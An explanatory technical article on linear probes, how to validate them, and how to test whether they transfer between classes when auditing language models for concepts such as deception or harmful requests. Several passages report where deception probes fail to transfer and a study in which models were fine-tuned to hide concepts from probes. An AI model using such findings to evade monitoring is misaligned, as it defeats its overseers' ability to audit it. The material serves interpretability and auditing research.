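# Linear probe transfer between classes, and what it can show when auditing a model for unseen concepts

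## What a linear probe measures and what transfer between classes adds

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to detect some property of the network's input. Training the probe does not change the network. If a probe separates true statements from false ones using only numbers computed inside a language model, those numbers carry information about whether the statements are true. Auditors use probes to look for things that a model's answers may not reveal, such as deception. They seldom have examples of everything they might find, so it matters whether a probe trained on one kind of input also works on another.

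The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. A layer cannot add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, so the error fell because the later layers arrange the existing information in a form that a linear rule can extract. A probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract information from a layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces similar work on word vectors back to 2015.

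### Activations, scores and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. One sentence produces many activations, so anyone building a probe has to choose which ones to use.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models, used an experiment to choose which activations to probe. They saved a model's activations on the claim that Toronto is in Canada, then substituted them, one at a time, into a run on the claim that Chicago is in Canada. If a substitution pushed the model's verdict from false towards true, that activation mattered to the verdict. One group of such activations lay over the end of the statement and its full stop, and they took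 their probe's inputs from the full stop (at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model). The last word would have been a worse choice because activations there sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether true or false.

The property to detect, here truth or falsehood, is the concept. A kind of input within which the concept can be present or absent is a class: statements about cities form one class and statements about arithmetic another. The probe gives an activation x the score

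s(x) = w · x + b

where w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score grows as x moves along it. A concept is linearly separable within a class if some flat boundary leaves all examples with the concept on one side and all the others on the other.

There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the average penalty small, where the penalty is −log p for an example with the concept and −log(1 − p) for one without it. The alternative needs no optimisation. It takes the mean activation of the examples with the concept, μ₊, and the mean of those without it, μ₋, and sets w = μ₊ − μ₋. (The distance between these means, in units of the spread within each group, is the separation.)

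Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions, and Marks and Tegmark explain why. The statements may also vary in a second feature, unrelated to truth, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts w away from the second feature, because this separates the training data more cleanly. The difference of means stays on the truth direction. With unlimited data and the same covariance Σ within each group, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference of means by Σ⁻¹ when they test the probe on data like its training data, but not when they test it on another dataset.

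A probe flags an input when the input's score is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a probe for falsehood gives four false statements the scores 2.1, 1.4, 0.6 and −0.3, and four true ones 0.9, −0.2, −0.8 and −1.5. With the threshold at 0, it flags three of the four false statements, a sensitivity of 0.75, and one of the four true ones, a false positive rate of 0.25. Raising the threshold to 1 lowers the false positive rate to 0 and the sensitivity to 0.5.

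The AUC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Of the 16 possible pairs here, 13 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly reversed.

If every score rose by 1, as could happen with a new class whose activations all lie further along w, the AUC would still be 0.81. But the old threshold of 0 would now flag all four false statements and three of the four true ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, in each of four model families, probes for harmful requests trained on a base model kept a similar AUC on two successors of that model. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of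 prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that merely sounded harmful. A claim that a probe transfers is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### Decoding, representing and using

A good score on held-out statements shows that the concept can be decoded linearly at that layer and in that class. People often go further and conclude that the model represents the concept as a direction and that it uses the concept.

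The claim about directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising, in 2022, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch) formalised it with pairs that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". If gender is a direction, the step from one member to the other should point the same way in every pair that differs only in gender. This is a stronger requirement than decodability, because a probe for falsehood in statements about cities needs only some direction that works for cities.

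Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. A strong version, that all features are directions, has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle. No finding could refute a weak version, that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. They cite a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where the result depended on the concept chosen. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ over which representations count as the same. This difference matters in practice because the relevant direction in the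 harmful-request study was rotated by up to 35 degrees in the successor models, and the old probes still worked.

A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses a concept, because that depends on what happens after the activation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Probes had found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so the amount deleted explains only part of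 that fall.

Even two probes for the same concept can differ in how much their directions affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along a probe's direction while the model classified statements about Spanish words as true or false. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with probes trained on statements about cities, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77. The two probes were about equally accurate at classifying the same Spanish statements.

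Neuroscientists debated this earlier. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, which infers what brain activity represents from what can be decoded from it. Researchers can decode motion from brain scans better in the primary visual cortex than in area MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein hold that a representation must carry information and play a role in the system because of that information, so their definition of representation includes use. Lee and colleagues distinguish formation from use, which suits probing better because different experiments test the two.

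### Why transfer is the harder test

Transfer is how well a probe trained in one class performs in another without retraining. It bears mostly on the claim about directions. It too has a history in brain research, and *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviews experiments of this design. In the standard illustration, a classifier learns to tell apples from bananas using the brain activity of people who see them, and the experimenter then tests it on the brain activity of people who touch them. The review also describes a study in which participants either watched or performed the three gestures of rock, paper, scissors. In one brain region, a classifier could identify the gesture above chance both when participants watched it and when they performed it, but a classifier trained on one condition failed on the other. The region may hold two intermingled populations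 of neurons, each with its own code.

In a language model, the counterpart is a concept that has a good direction in each class, but these directions have little alignment (the cosine of the angle between them). Accuracy within a class cannot reveal this, even on carefully held-out examples, because those examples share everything that is typical of the class.

Test questions from the same templates as the training questions also share their wording. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), on moral reasoning in language models, compared a probe with classifiers that used only word statistics. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 1.000 on questions from the same templates but fell to 0.500 and 0.438 on rewritten ones. The activation probe scored 0.594 on the rewritten questions, better than the word statistics but worse than a hand-made list of keywords, which scored 0.750. Tests on the original templates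 alone would not have shown how small the probe's advantage over word statistics was.

A subtler problem is a feature that correlates positively with the concept in one class and negatively in another. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of city statements had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned them. For the same statements with "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained on city statements could therefore learn plausibility instead of truth and still score well on them. It would then do worse than chance on the negated statements, as probes that Marks and Tegmark deliberately trained on plausible and implausible text did on some datasets. By contrast, their probes trained on number comparisons in both forms, "larger than" and "smaller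 than", labelled over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in the two larger models, which shared topic or vocabulary can hardly explain.

A probe can transfer between classes by detecting a feature they share other than the concept being tested. In *Rift* (2026), a lie detector trained on one domain of facts and tested on two others reached an AUC of 1.000 in all six pairings. But the prompts had a common template across the domains, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have relied on it. Poor transfer, in turn, doesn't prove that the model lacks a shared direction. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted probes to a few of the main axes along which the training activations vary, and these probes performed almost as well as probes trained on the test data itself. The unrestricted probes transferred less well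 partly because they relied on surface features of the source data.

### Changing the class or changing the category

In the examples about truth, the concept stays fixed while the class changes. Researchers also use "transfer" to describe testing a detector for one category on another, such as testing a detector for requests about fraud on requests about weapons. Success suggests that the detector responds to a broader property common to both, such as harmfulness, but failure is not evidence that it detects fraud poorly.

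*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a test of this sort, in which harm probes were fitted on seven categories of harm and tested on an eighth. On a second corpus, with 14 categories, a probe carried over from another model by a rotation reached an AUC of 1.00 on the held-out categories. However, harmful and benign prompts are very easy to tell apart in that corpus, so the figure is weak evidence about subtler harms. Deception probes have transferred less well. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives a transfer matrix for several deception datasets, which is a table of scores for every pair of training class and test class. A probe trained on the Role dataset scored 0.854 on the MASK dataset in a 4-billion-parameter model, but 0.222, far below chance, in a 27-billion-parameter model. Choosing the layer to suit the test data did not help on average.

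That matrix could show one concept that fails to transfer between classes or several concepts that people all call deception, depending on how one defines the concept. An auditor should settle the definition before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to call every success a shared concept and every failure a different one.

When auditing a model for an unseen concept, it is natural to try a probe trained on other categories. A concept can be unseen in two senses. In the first, the auditor has no labelled examples of it, although it appeared often in the model's training data and the model may represent it well. A harm category left out of a probe's training data is unseen only in this sense. In the second, the developers have tried to keep the concept out of the model, either by filtering its training data or by removing the knowledge afterwards. If the probe finds nothing in the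 first case, it may have missed a concept the model does represent. In the second case, finding nothing is the hoped-for result, but the auditor still has to determine whether the concept is absent or the probe is poor.

Experimenters can build test cases for that first sense. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) fine-tuned models to hide one of five concepts, then trained probes to identify the hidden concept under one combination of prompting and fine-tuning conditions and tested them under the others. The probes transferred across many of the combinations, where chance accuracy was 20%. But the experimenters had labels to train on because they had planted the concepts, and an outside auditor of the same models would not have those labels.

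## Checking the probe within one class

Before testing a probe in a second class, auditors need to know that it detects the concept in the first. Accuracy on the training examples is almost no evidence of this, because activations have so many dimensions that a flat boundary can usually separate any two groups of them, even groups chosen at random.

### Why a perfect fit is cheap

Thomas Cover, an information theorist, proved the relevant result in 1965. Suppose N points lie in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no three are on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. There are 2^N ways to label the points positive or negative, and a flat boundary can separate exactly

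2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. With 1,000 examples, the sum includes every C(999, k) that isn't zero, so it equals 2^999, and doubling it gives 2^1000, the number of possible labellings. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion, because the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers (the weights and the constant) and 1,000 examples impose only 1,000 equations on them. A flat boundary is guaranteed to separate every labelling only up to 4,097 examples. With 8,194 examples it can separate exactly half of the labellings,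 and with 9,000 it can separate fewer than one in 10^15.

Real activations need not be in general position. For example, no boundary can separate two prompts with identical activations. But results in practice are close to what the theorem predicts. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as dogs and buildings, on a late layer of ResNet-50. They trained each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and all 148 probes classified every training image correctly. In *RAPTOR*, a study of probes for steering language models, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the training examples in each of six text datasets at each of 28 layers, and succeeded in 152 of the 168 combinations. Their fitting procedure did not always converge, so they treat the count as a diagnostic, not as proof. One dataset, Common, was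 separable at 24 of the 28 layers, but on its held-out examples their probes stayed below 75% accuracy in all six models they tested, even at the best layer.

Separability also leaves the probe's direction undetermined. Many boundaries fit the training data equally well, and plain logistic regression has no best one because its loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observed that different optimisation methods then produce different directions. Two probes with the same training accuracy can therefore transfer very differently. The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights. Gao and colleagues tested its effect by repeatedly dropping a random fifth of the data and retraining. The resulting directions had a typical cosine of 0.90 with one another when the penalty was tuned, compared with 0.81 when it was fixed.

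### Held-out examples, grouped by template

Testing a probe on held-out examples can reveal that it has merely fitted noise, but not that it has learned features that accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this with probes trained only on images without the concept. For example, after training an ordinary probe for horses, they collected 50 horseless images that it had wrongly flagged, then trained a second probe to separate these from other horseless images. Across the 148 concepts, the second probes detected the real concept in held-out images with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar scenes. Some of the overlap is expected because the first probe's errors were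 used to train the second, but an accuracy of 81% is clearly poor evidence that a probe has isolated a concept from its surroundings.

In text, the accompanying feature is often a shared template. The remedy is to keep all text from one template on the same side of the split. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* did this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts that share alarming words. For example, one prompt is about killing a Python process, and its counterpart is about killing a person. The study sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each harmless type with its harmful counterpart. For each group, it chose the layer and trained the probe using only the other seven, then tested the probe on the group left out. The probes on the four base models reached AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931. Any two of the eight training sets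 share six groups, so the eight results aren't independent, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow.

Grouping doesn't always lower the score. When Gao and colleagues kept each city within one part of the data, their probes still classified city statements with over 99% accuracy at the best layer. On the CounterFact dataset, grouping by subject cut their method's average lead over a rival from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01. A random split can therefore mislead someone choosing between two probes, even when each probe's score is roughly right.

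Holding out a whole source is an even stricter test. *Rule vs. Consequence* trains a probe to separate moral questions that cite a rule from those that cite consequences, using three of its four sources and testing on the fourth, with each source held out in turn. The probe scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.900 on three of the sources, but only 0.517 on the one where both kinds of question begin with "Given that". The paper's average of 0.967 excludes that source, and including it lowers the average to 0.854. The direction learned without the "Given that" source had a cosine of 0.835 with the direction learned from all four, which is higher than the cosine for either run that scored 1.000. Leaving that source out changed the direction little, so the perfect scores probably depended a good deal on the questions' opening words.

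### Random labels

Another check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. Its accuracy on the training examples will often still be 100%, as expected from Cover's result. Its accuracy on held-out examples should be at chance, and a higher score suggests a mistake in the procedure, such as picking the best of many layers by their test scores.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a harder check for probes that classify individual words, such as by part of speech. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label, which also works on held-out sentences because the same words recur. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the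 control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, and may have done little more than memorise each word's label. A probe that scores 93% and 60% is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity of 33 points makes it much better evidence about the activations.

The same idea works for whole statements. To check a truth probe, one could give each city a random label and test how well a probe predicts that label in new statements about the same cities. If the test set contains only new cities, memorised labels don't help and the control accuracy falls to chance, which is another reason to group the data.

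Control labels can also help interpret a geometric measurement, such as how far the direction for harmful requests rotates in successor models. To find out whether this rotation was unusually large, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* computed 38 more directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Thirty-five of these labels covered every way of dividing eight prompt groups into two sets of four. In the successors made by distillation (training on text written by a stronger model), the 38 directions rotated about as much as the harm direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the harm direction in every family.

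The rotation also reduced the old probes' separation less than expected from the angle alone. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, and the two groups of activations were round Gaussian clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the successor, which is 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The old probes kept 88% to 98%, possibly because some of the rotation was at right angles to w, where it can't affect the score.

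### An untrained copy of the model

A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm or truth, so if a probe works on its activations, the information must come from the input and the architecture. Maruyama and Pace examined this with Olmo 3 7B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. Their report is an exploratory LessWrong post that was not peer reviewed, and its figures are approximate. At 39 checkpoints, they computed difference-of-means probes for seven categories of harmful prompts, using ordinary instructions as the harmless examples.

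The AUC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialisation, and it stayed there, although they had expected it to rise as the model learned. A probe can score this high on a model with random weights because different words still produce different activations, and a linear rule can add up the evidence from words typical of harmful prompts.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. The AUC at early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but it rose unevenly over training and was high again by the final checkpoints. The finished model therefore seems to represent more than word identity, although the original test could not have shown this. The untrained model's AUC was closer to chance, at about 0.5 to 0.7, on a test set where each harmless prompt kept the structure of a harmful one but not its harmful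 content. Rephrasing those harmless prompts raised the early AUC again, because the two groups now differed in phrasing. A rewrite meant to remove one shortcut can easily add another, and testing the probe on the untrained model is a good way to catch this.

### A classifier that sees only the words

If no untrained copy is available, a classifier trained on the text alone gives a similar comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* fitted logistic regression to counts of single words, word pairs and short character sequences, using the same training groups as for the probes. On XSTest, character sequences did best, with an AUC of 0.728. Single words scored 0.679, and prompt length scored 0.508, which is close to chance. The probes beat the best of these by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and beat it in every group of every model family. XSTest prompts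 are designed to defeat keyword matching, and on them the activations clearly provided information that these text features did not.

Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, an independent collection of harmful prompts and of harmless ones that sound dangerous. The text classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840, so the probes' margin ranged from 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals overlap, to 0.20 in the largest model. At the default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions and 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts. They also flagged many of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which suggests that they detect the appearance of harm as well as harm itself. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

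The moral-reasoning probe did worse, scoring below a hand-made keyword list on the study's rewritten questions. The probe got only 19 of the 32 questions right, while the list got 24. Random guessing would get 19 or more right about 19% of the time, and 24 or more less than 1% of the time. The probe's result is therefore consistent with no generalisation beyond the training templates. *Rule vs.Consequence* suggests that the keywords survived the rewriting because a question has to signal whether it is about a rule or about consequences, and some of the usual markers are hard to avoid.

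The same study has better evidence that the direction affects the model's output. Adding the direction to the activations shifted the model's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" more than twice as far as adding random directions did. In three models, the direction for the style of the question was also nearly uncorrelated with the direction for whether the action was permissible. But a direction that encodes the presence of phrases such as "the social rule" could have both properties, so neither finding resolves the objection about keywords.

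### How much of the activation the concept explains

A probe that passes these controls still doesn't show how prominent the concept is in the model's activations. The concept might account for most of their variation, or it might be one of a vast number of quantities that a linear rule can extract from them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, developed a theory of the difference between these two cases and tested it on image models. Their probes predict continuous properties of a scene, such as an object's position, which they call latents. They measure success by R², the share of variance that a prediction explains.

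Their first proposition extends an older result about random features, which are quantities computed from the input by formulas with randomly drawn parameters. Let k be the number of latents, K a bound on the size of the features, and R a bound on how complicated each latent is as a function of the input. If the number of features d satisfies

d ≥ kK²R² / (aq),

then, with probability at least 1 − q, some linear rule recovers the latents with a mean squared error of at most a. The proof writes each latent as a weighted average over all possible random features. A sample of d features estimates this average with an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d, and Markov's inequality turns the expected error into a probability. With two latents, K = R = 1, a = 0.01 and q = 0.05, 4,000 features are enough.

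Cover's result is about fitting the training examples, whereas this proposition also applies to new inputs, so held-out accuracy alone cannot rule out a random feature map. But the proposition requires R to be finite, and the number of features needed grows with the square of R. A few hundred features may be enough for an object's position in a simple drawing, while a concept such as deception could need astronomically many.

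Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this case with what they call a linear world model, in which the activation has the form

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x).

Here z(x) is the vector of latents, rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance. W and μ are fixed, and the residual ε is uncorrelated with the latents. The variance of ε must be at most σ² times the variance of Wz. When σ² is small, most of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the latents. This is a much stronger condition than a probe being able to recover the latents.

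They propose three tests for it. One is reverse predictivity, the R² for predicting the activation from the latents. Suppose an activation consists of two latents and 98 unrelated numbers, all with unit variance. A probe recovers the latents perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 2/100 = 0.02. With r independent latents, this score can't exceed the share of variance in the top r principal components, the axes along which the activations vary most.

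Spectral concentration measures where the latents lie among the principal axes. It is the share of variance that the latents linearly explain, averaged across the top r principal components after rescaling them to equal variance. The third test, transfer, checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

#### The simulation

To check the tests on a case where the truth is known, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two latents at random from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to a small network. They compared networks with random weights to networks trained to report the latents. Ordinary probes stopped distinguishing the two kinds of network at a width of about 100 units, where both had an R² near 1. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for random weights and 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay, which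 penalises large weights. For networks trained without weight decay, it was 0.78, although the probe's accuracy was still perfect. Weight decay raised the reverse R² because reading a latent from a direction with little variance takes large weights.

The other two tests were less clear-cut in wide networks. At 1,024 units, spectral concentration rose to 0.71 for random weights, compared with almost 1 for the trained networks. When probes trained on points near the centre of the square were tested on points further out, the wide random networks did almost as well as the trained ones.

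#### A pretrained image model

SVG-World, built as a realistic test, renders the same layouts of four people and two animals in two styles, with 10,000 images in each: AquaWorld, with a dolphin and a turtle, and WestWorld, with two horses. The probes predict the 12 coordinates that give the positions of the people and animals. They use activations from DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained without labels, and from a copy with random weights. In the table, the first three rows use the model's summary activation for the whole image, and the last two use the average over image patches.

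| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² on the top 32 components, rescaled | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The probe's R² for random weights depends heavily on the ridge penalty. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation doubled that R² to 0.66, so a badly tuned control can make a pretrained model look better than it is. Even after tuning, the pretrained model stayed ahead for the animals, which are small in the image. In the reverse direction, the pretrained model's advantage is about tenfold, but its score is still low. In AquaWorld, the positions explained 21% of the variance, while any linear image of them could have explained at most 61%. The pretrained model therefore reached 35% of the ceiling,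 against 5% with random weights.

Before testing transfer between styles, Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each style's mean activation. Changing the style lowered the correlation by about the same amount for the pretrained and random networks, so the gap between them barely moved (0.41 within a style and 0.42 across styles). The researchers call the contribution of pretraining "style-invariant", which is true of the gap, but the pretrained probe still lost more than a quarter of its correlation. The scale of its predictions didn't carry over either. Without recalibration, R² in the new style fell as low as −58.8, far worse than always predicting the average position. Rescaling the output using half of the new images raised R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random weights. The two styles therefore partly share directions for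 position, and random features don't explain this well. A user who needed accurate positions in the second style would still have to train a new probe.

Five other pretrained image transformers also had higher reverse R² on SVG-World than their random copies. In the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a more accurate probe than the smallest (R² of 0.914 against 0.855), but its latents were less prominent (reverse R² of 0.169 against 0.257). On photographs of celebrities, with annotated attributes as the latents, pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and random copies 7% to 11%. But on two standard sets of synthetic images, the pretrained model had a more accurate probe than its random copies and a lower reverse R². The random copies' activations varied along only a few axes on these images, so a few latents could easily explain a large share of the variance.

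Kutluozen and colleagues note that low scores rule out only a linear code for the chosen latents that dominates the variance of the activations. A latent encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low, and so can one in superposition, where many features share the same dimensions. High scores don't prove that the model is a linear world model, because the tests check only necessary conditions. The experiments cover only image models, but the same calculations would work for a language model once someone has specified the latents.

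Low scores are harder to interpret in an audit. An auditor is usually looking for a single concept, such as deception, which probably accounts for little of the variance in a language model that handles every subject. A low reverse R² is therefore expected even if the concept has an excellent direction. Transfer is more useful here because a direction can work in a second class even if it carries little of the variance.

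## Running the transfer test in both directions

Testing transfer between two classes in both directions takes two probes, one trained on each class. The researcher scores each probe on held-out examples from its own class and on examples from the other class, which gives four scores. With k classes, the transfer matrix has k² scores, and the diagonal holds each probe's score on its own class. How much the matrix can show depends on how the researcher chose the classes and examples.

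### Building the matrix

The classes should share the concept and differ in surface features such as topic, template and vocabulary. Successful transfer shows little if the classes share a template, as the domains in *Rift* did. But if every surface feature differs at once, a failure has too many possible causes. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, therefore varied the writing style, medical specialty and source exam separately when testing probes that distinguish right from wrong answers to medical exam questions.

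The examples without the concept also need to be comparable across classes. If the wrong answers are absurd in one class and nearly right in another, a probe trained on the absurd ones may learn to detect absurdity. Mishra and colleagues paired each of 500 questions with its correct answer and with one of the exam's own wrong answers, and kept both versions together in either the training set or the test set. Training sets should also be the same size across classes, or a class may look like a poor source only because its probe was trained on less data.

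The researcher should fix the layer and token position before seeing any transfer scores. Marks and Tegmark plotted true and false statements about cities, with and without "not", at successive layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In early layers, the direction separating true from false in the plain statements was opposite to the one in the negated statements. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they were the same. A researcher who chose the layer after seeing the scores could therefore report reversed transfer, no transfer or good transfer from the same model.

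In the medical study, changing the writing style lowered AUC by an average of 0.095 when each style used its own best layer, as judged on the test questions. When the layer was chosen from textbook-style questions alone, the average drop was 0.160. An auditor with no labels in the other styles would have to choose the layer this way. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, chose the layer where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each group. An auditor can apply this rule to the training class alone.

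Each probe is then tested on the same held-out examples of every class. Scores on any one class are comparable across probes, since the class is equally hard for all of them. If even the probe trained on a class does badly on it, another probe's low score on that class is little evidence about transfer.

Training another probe on all classes together helps to interpret transfer failures, but its success doesn't show that the classes share a direction for the concept. If the concept's directions in two classes are at right angles, a probe pointing halfway between them keeps 1/√2, or 71%, of the separation in each class, assuming the spread is equal in all directions. It can therefore work well in both classes even though neither class's own probe transfers. If the two directions are exactly opposite, no single linear probe works in both classes, because any weighted sum that raises the average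 score of the positives in one class lowers it in the other. Leaving one class out of the training pool and testing the probe on that class is a more demanding test.

### Why transfer depends on alignment

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives the effect of alignment using red and blue squares and circles. The concept is being a square, and the two colours are the classes. Let u_red be the mean activation of the red squares minus that of the red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for the blue shapes. The alignment α is the cosine of the angle between u_red and u_blue.

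The red probe is a difference of means scaled to unit length, w = u_red/‖u_red‖. To find out what it does to blue shapes, measure their activations from the midpoint m between the two blue means, and project those means on w. The mean score of the blue squares is

w · (μ_blue squares − m) = ½ w · u_blue = ½ ‖u_blue‖ α,

and that of the blue circles is −½ ‖u_blue‖ α. Only the part of the blue difference that lies along the red direction survives the projection. If the scores within each blue group are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the probe misclassifies a share of the blue shapes equal to

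Φ(−‖u_blue‖ α / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The AUC follows from the same assumptions. The difference between the scores of a random blue square and a random blue circle has mean ‖u_blue‖ α and standard deviation √2 σ, so the AUC is Φ(‖u_blue‖ α / √2 σ).

The table gives both quantities when the blue means are four standard deviations apart, so that ‖u_blue‖/σ = 4.

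| Alignment α | Error in the new class | AUC in the new class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 31% | 0.76 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 84% | 0.08 |
| −1 | 98% | 0.002 |

At an alignment of 0.5, the two directions are 60 degrees apart, yet the AUC is still 0.92. A probe can therefore transfer well even when the directions differ greatly, if the target class is well separated.

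The cosine is the same in both directions, so for difference-of-means probes, red-to-blue and blue-to-red transfer should both be better than chance or both be worse. They can still differ in size because transfer also depends on the separation of the target class. A difference too large for this to explain is a sign that some other assumption has failed, which a test in one direction would not reveal.

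Yang and colleagues also break the mean activations into parts. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any four mean activations can be written as

r(s, c) = r₀ + s r_S + c r_C + sc r_SC.

Here r_S is the part of the shape direction common to both colours, r_C is the effect of colour, and r_SC is an interaction between the two. Subtracting circles from squares within one colour leaves 2(r_S + c r_SC), so the colour effect cancels and the interaction changes sign between red and blue. If r_S and r_SC are at right angles,

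α = (‖r_S‖² − ‖r_SC‖²) / (‖r_S‖² + ‖r_SC‖²).

If the interaction is half as long as the common part, α is 0.6. If the two are equally long, α is 0. If the interaction is longer, the probe ranks the shapes in the other colour mostly backwards.

In a small network trained on synthetic data, the measured error followed the formula closely, but the evidence from a language model is weaker. Yang and colleagues removed a nonlinear step just before the activations they probed in Gemma 4 E2B, which increased alignment for all 18 bilingual concepts. Transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

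Neuroscientists call the red-to-blue test cross-condition generalization. Bernardi and colleagues used it in 2020 on recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys. They called the cosine between the two differences the parallelism score.

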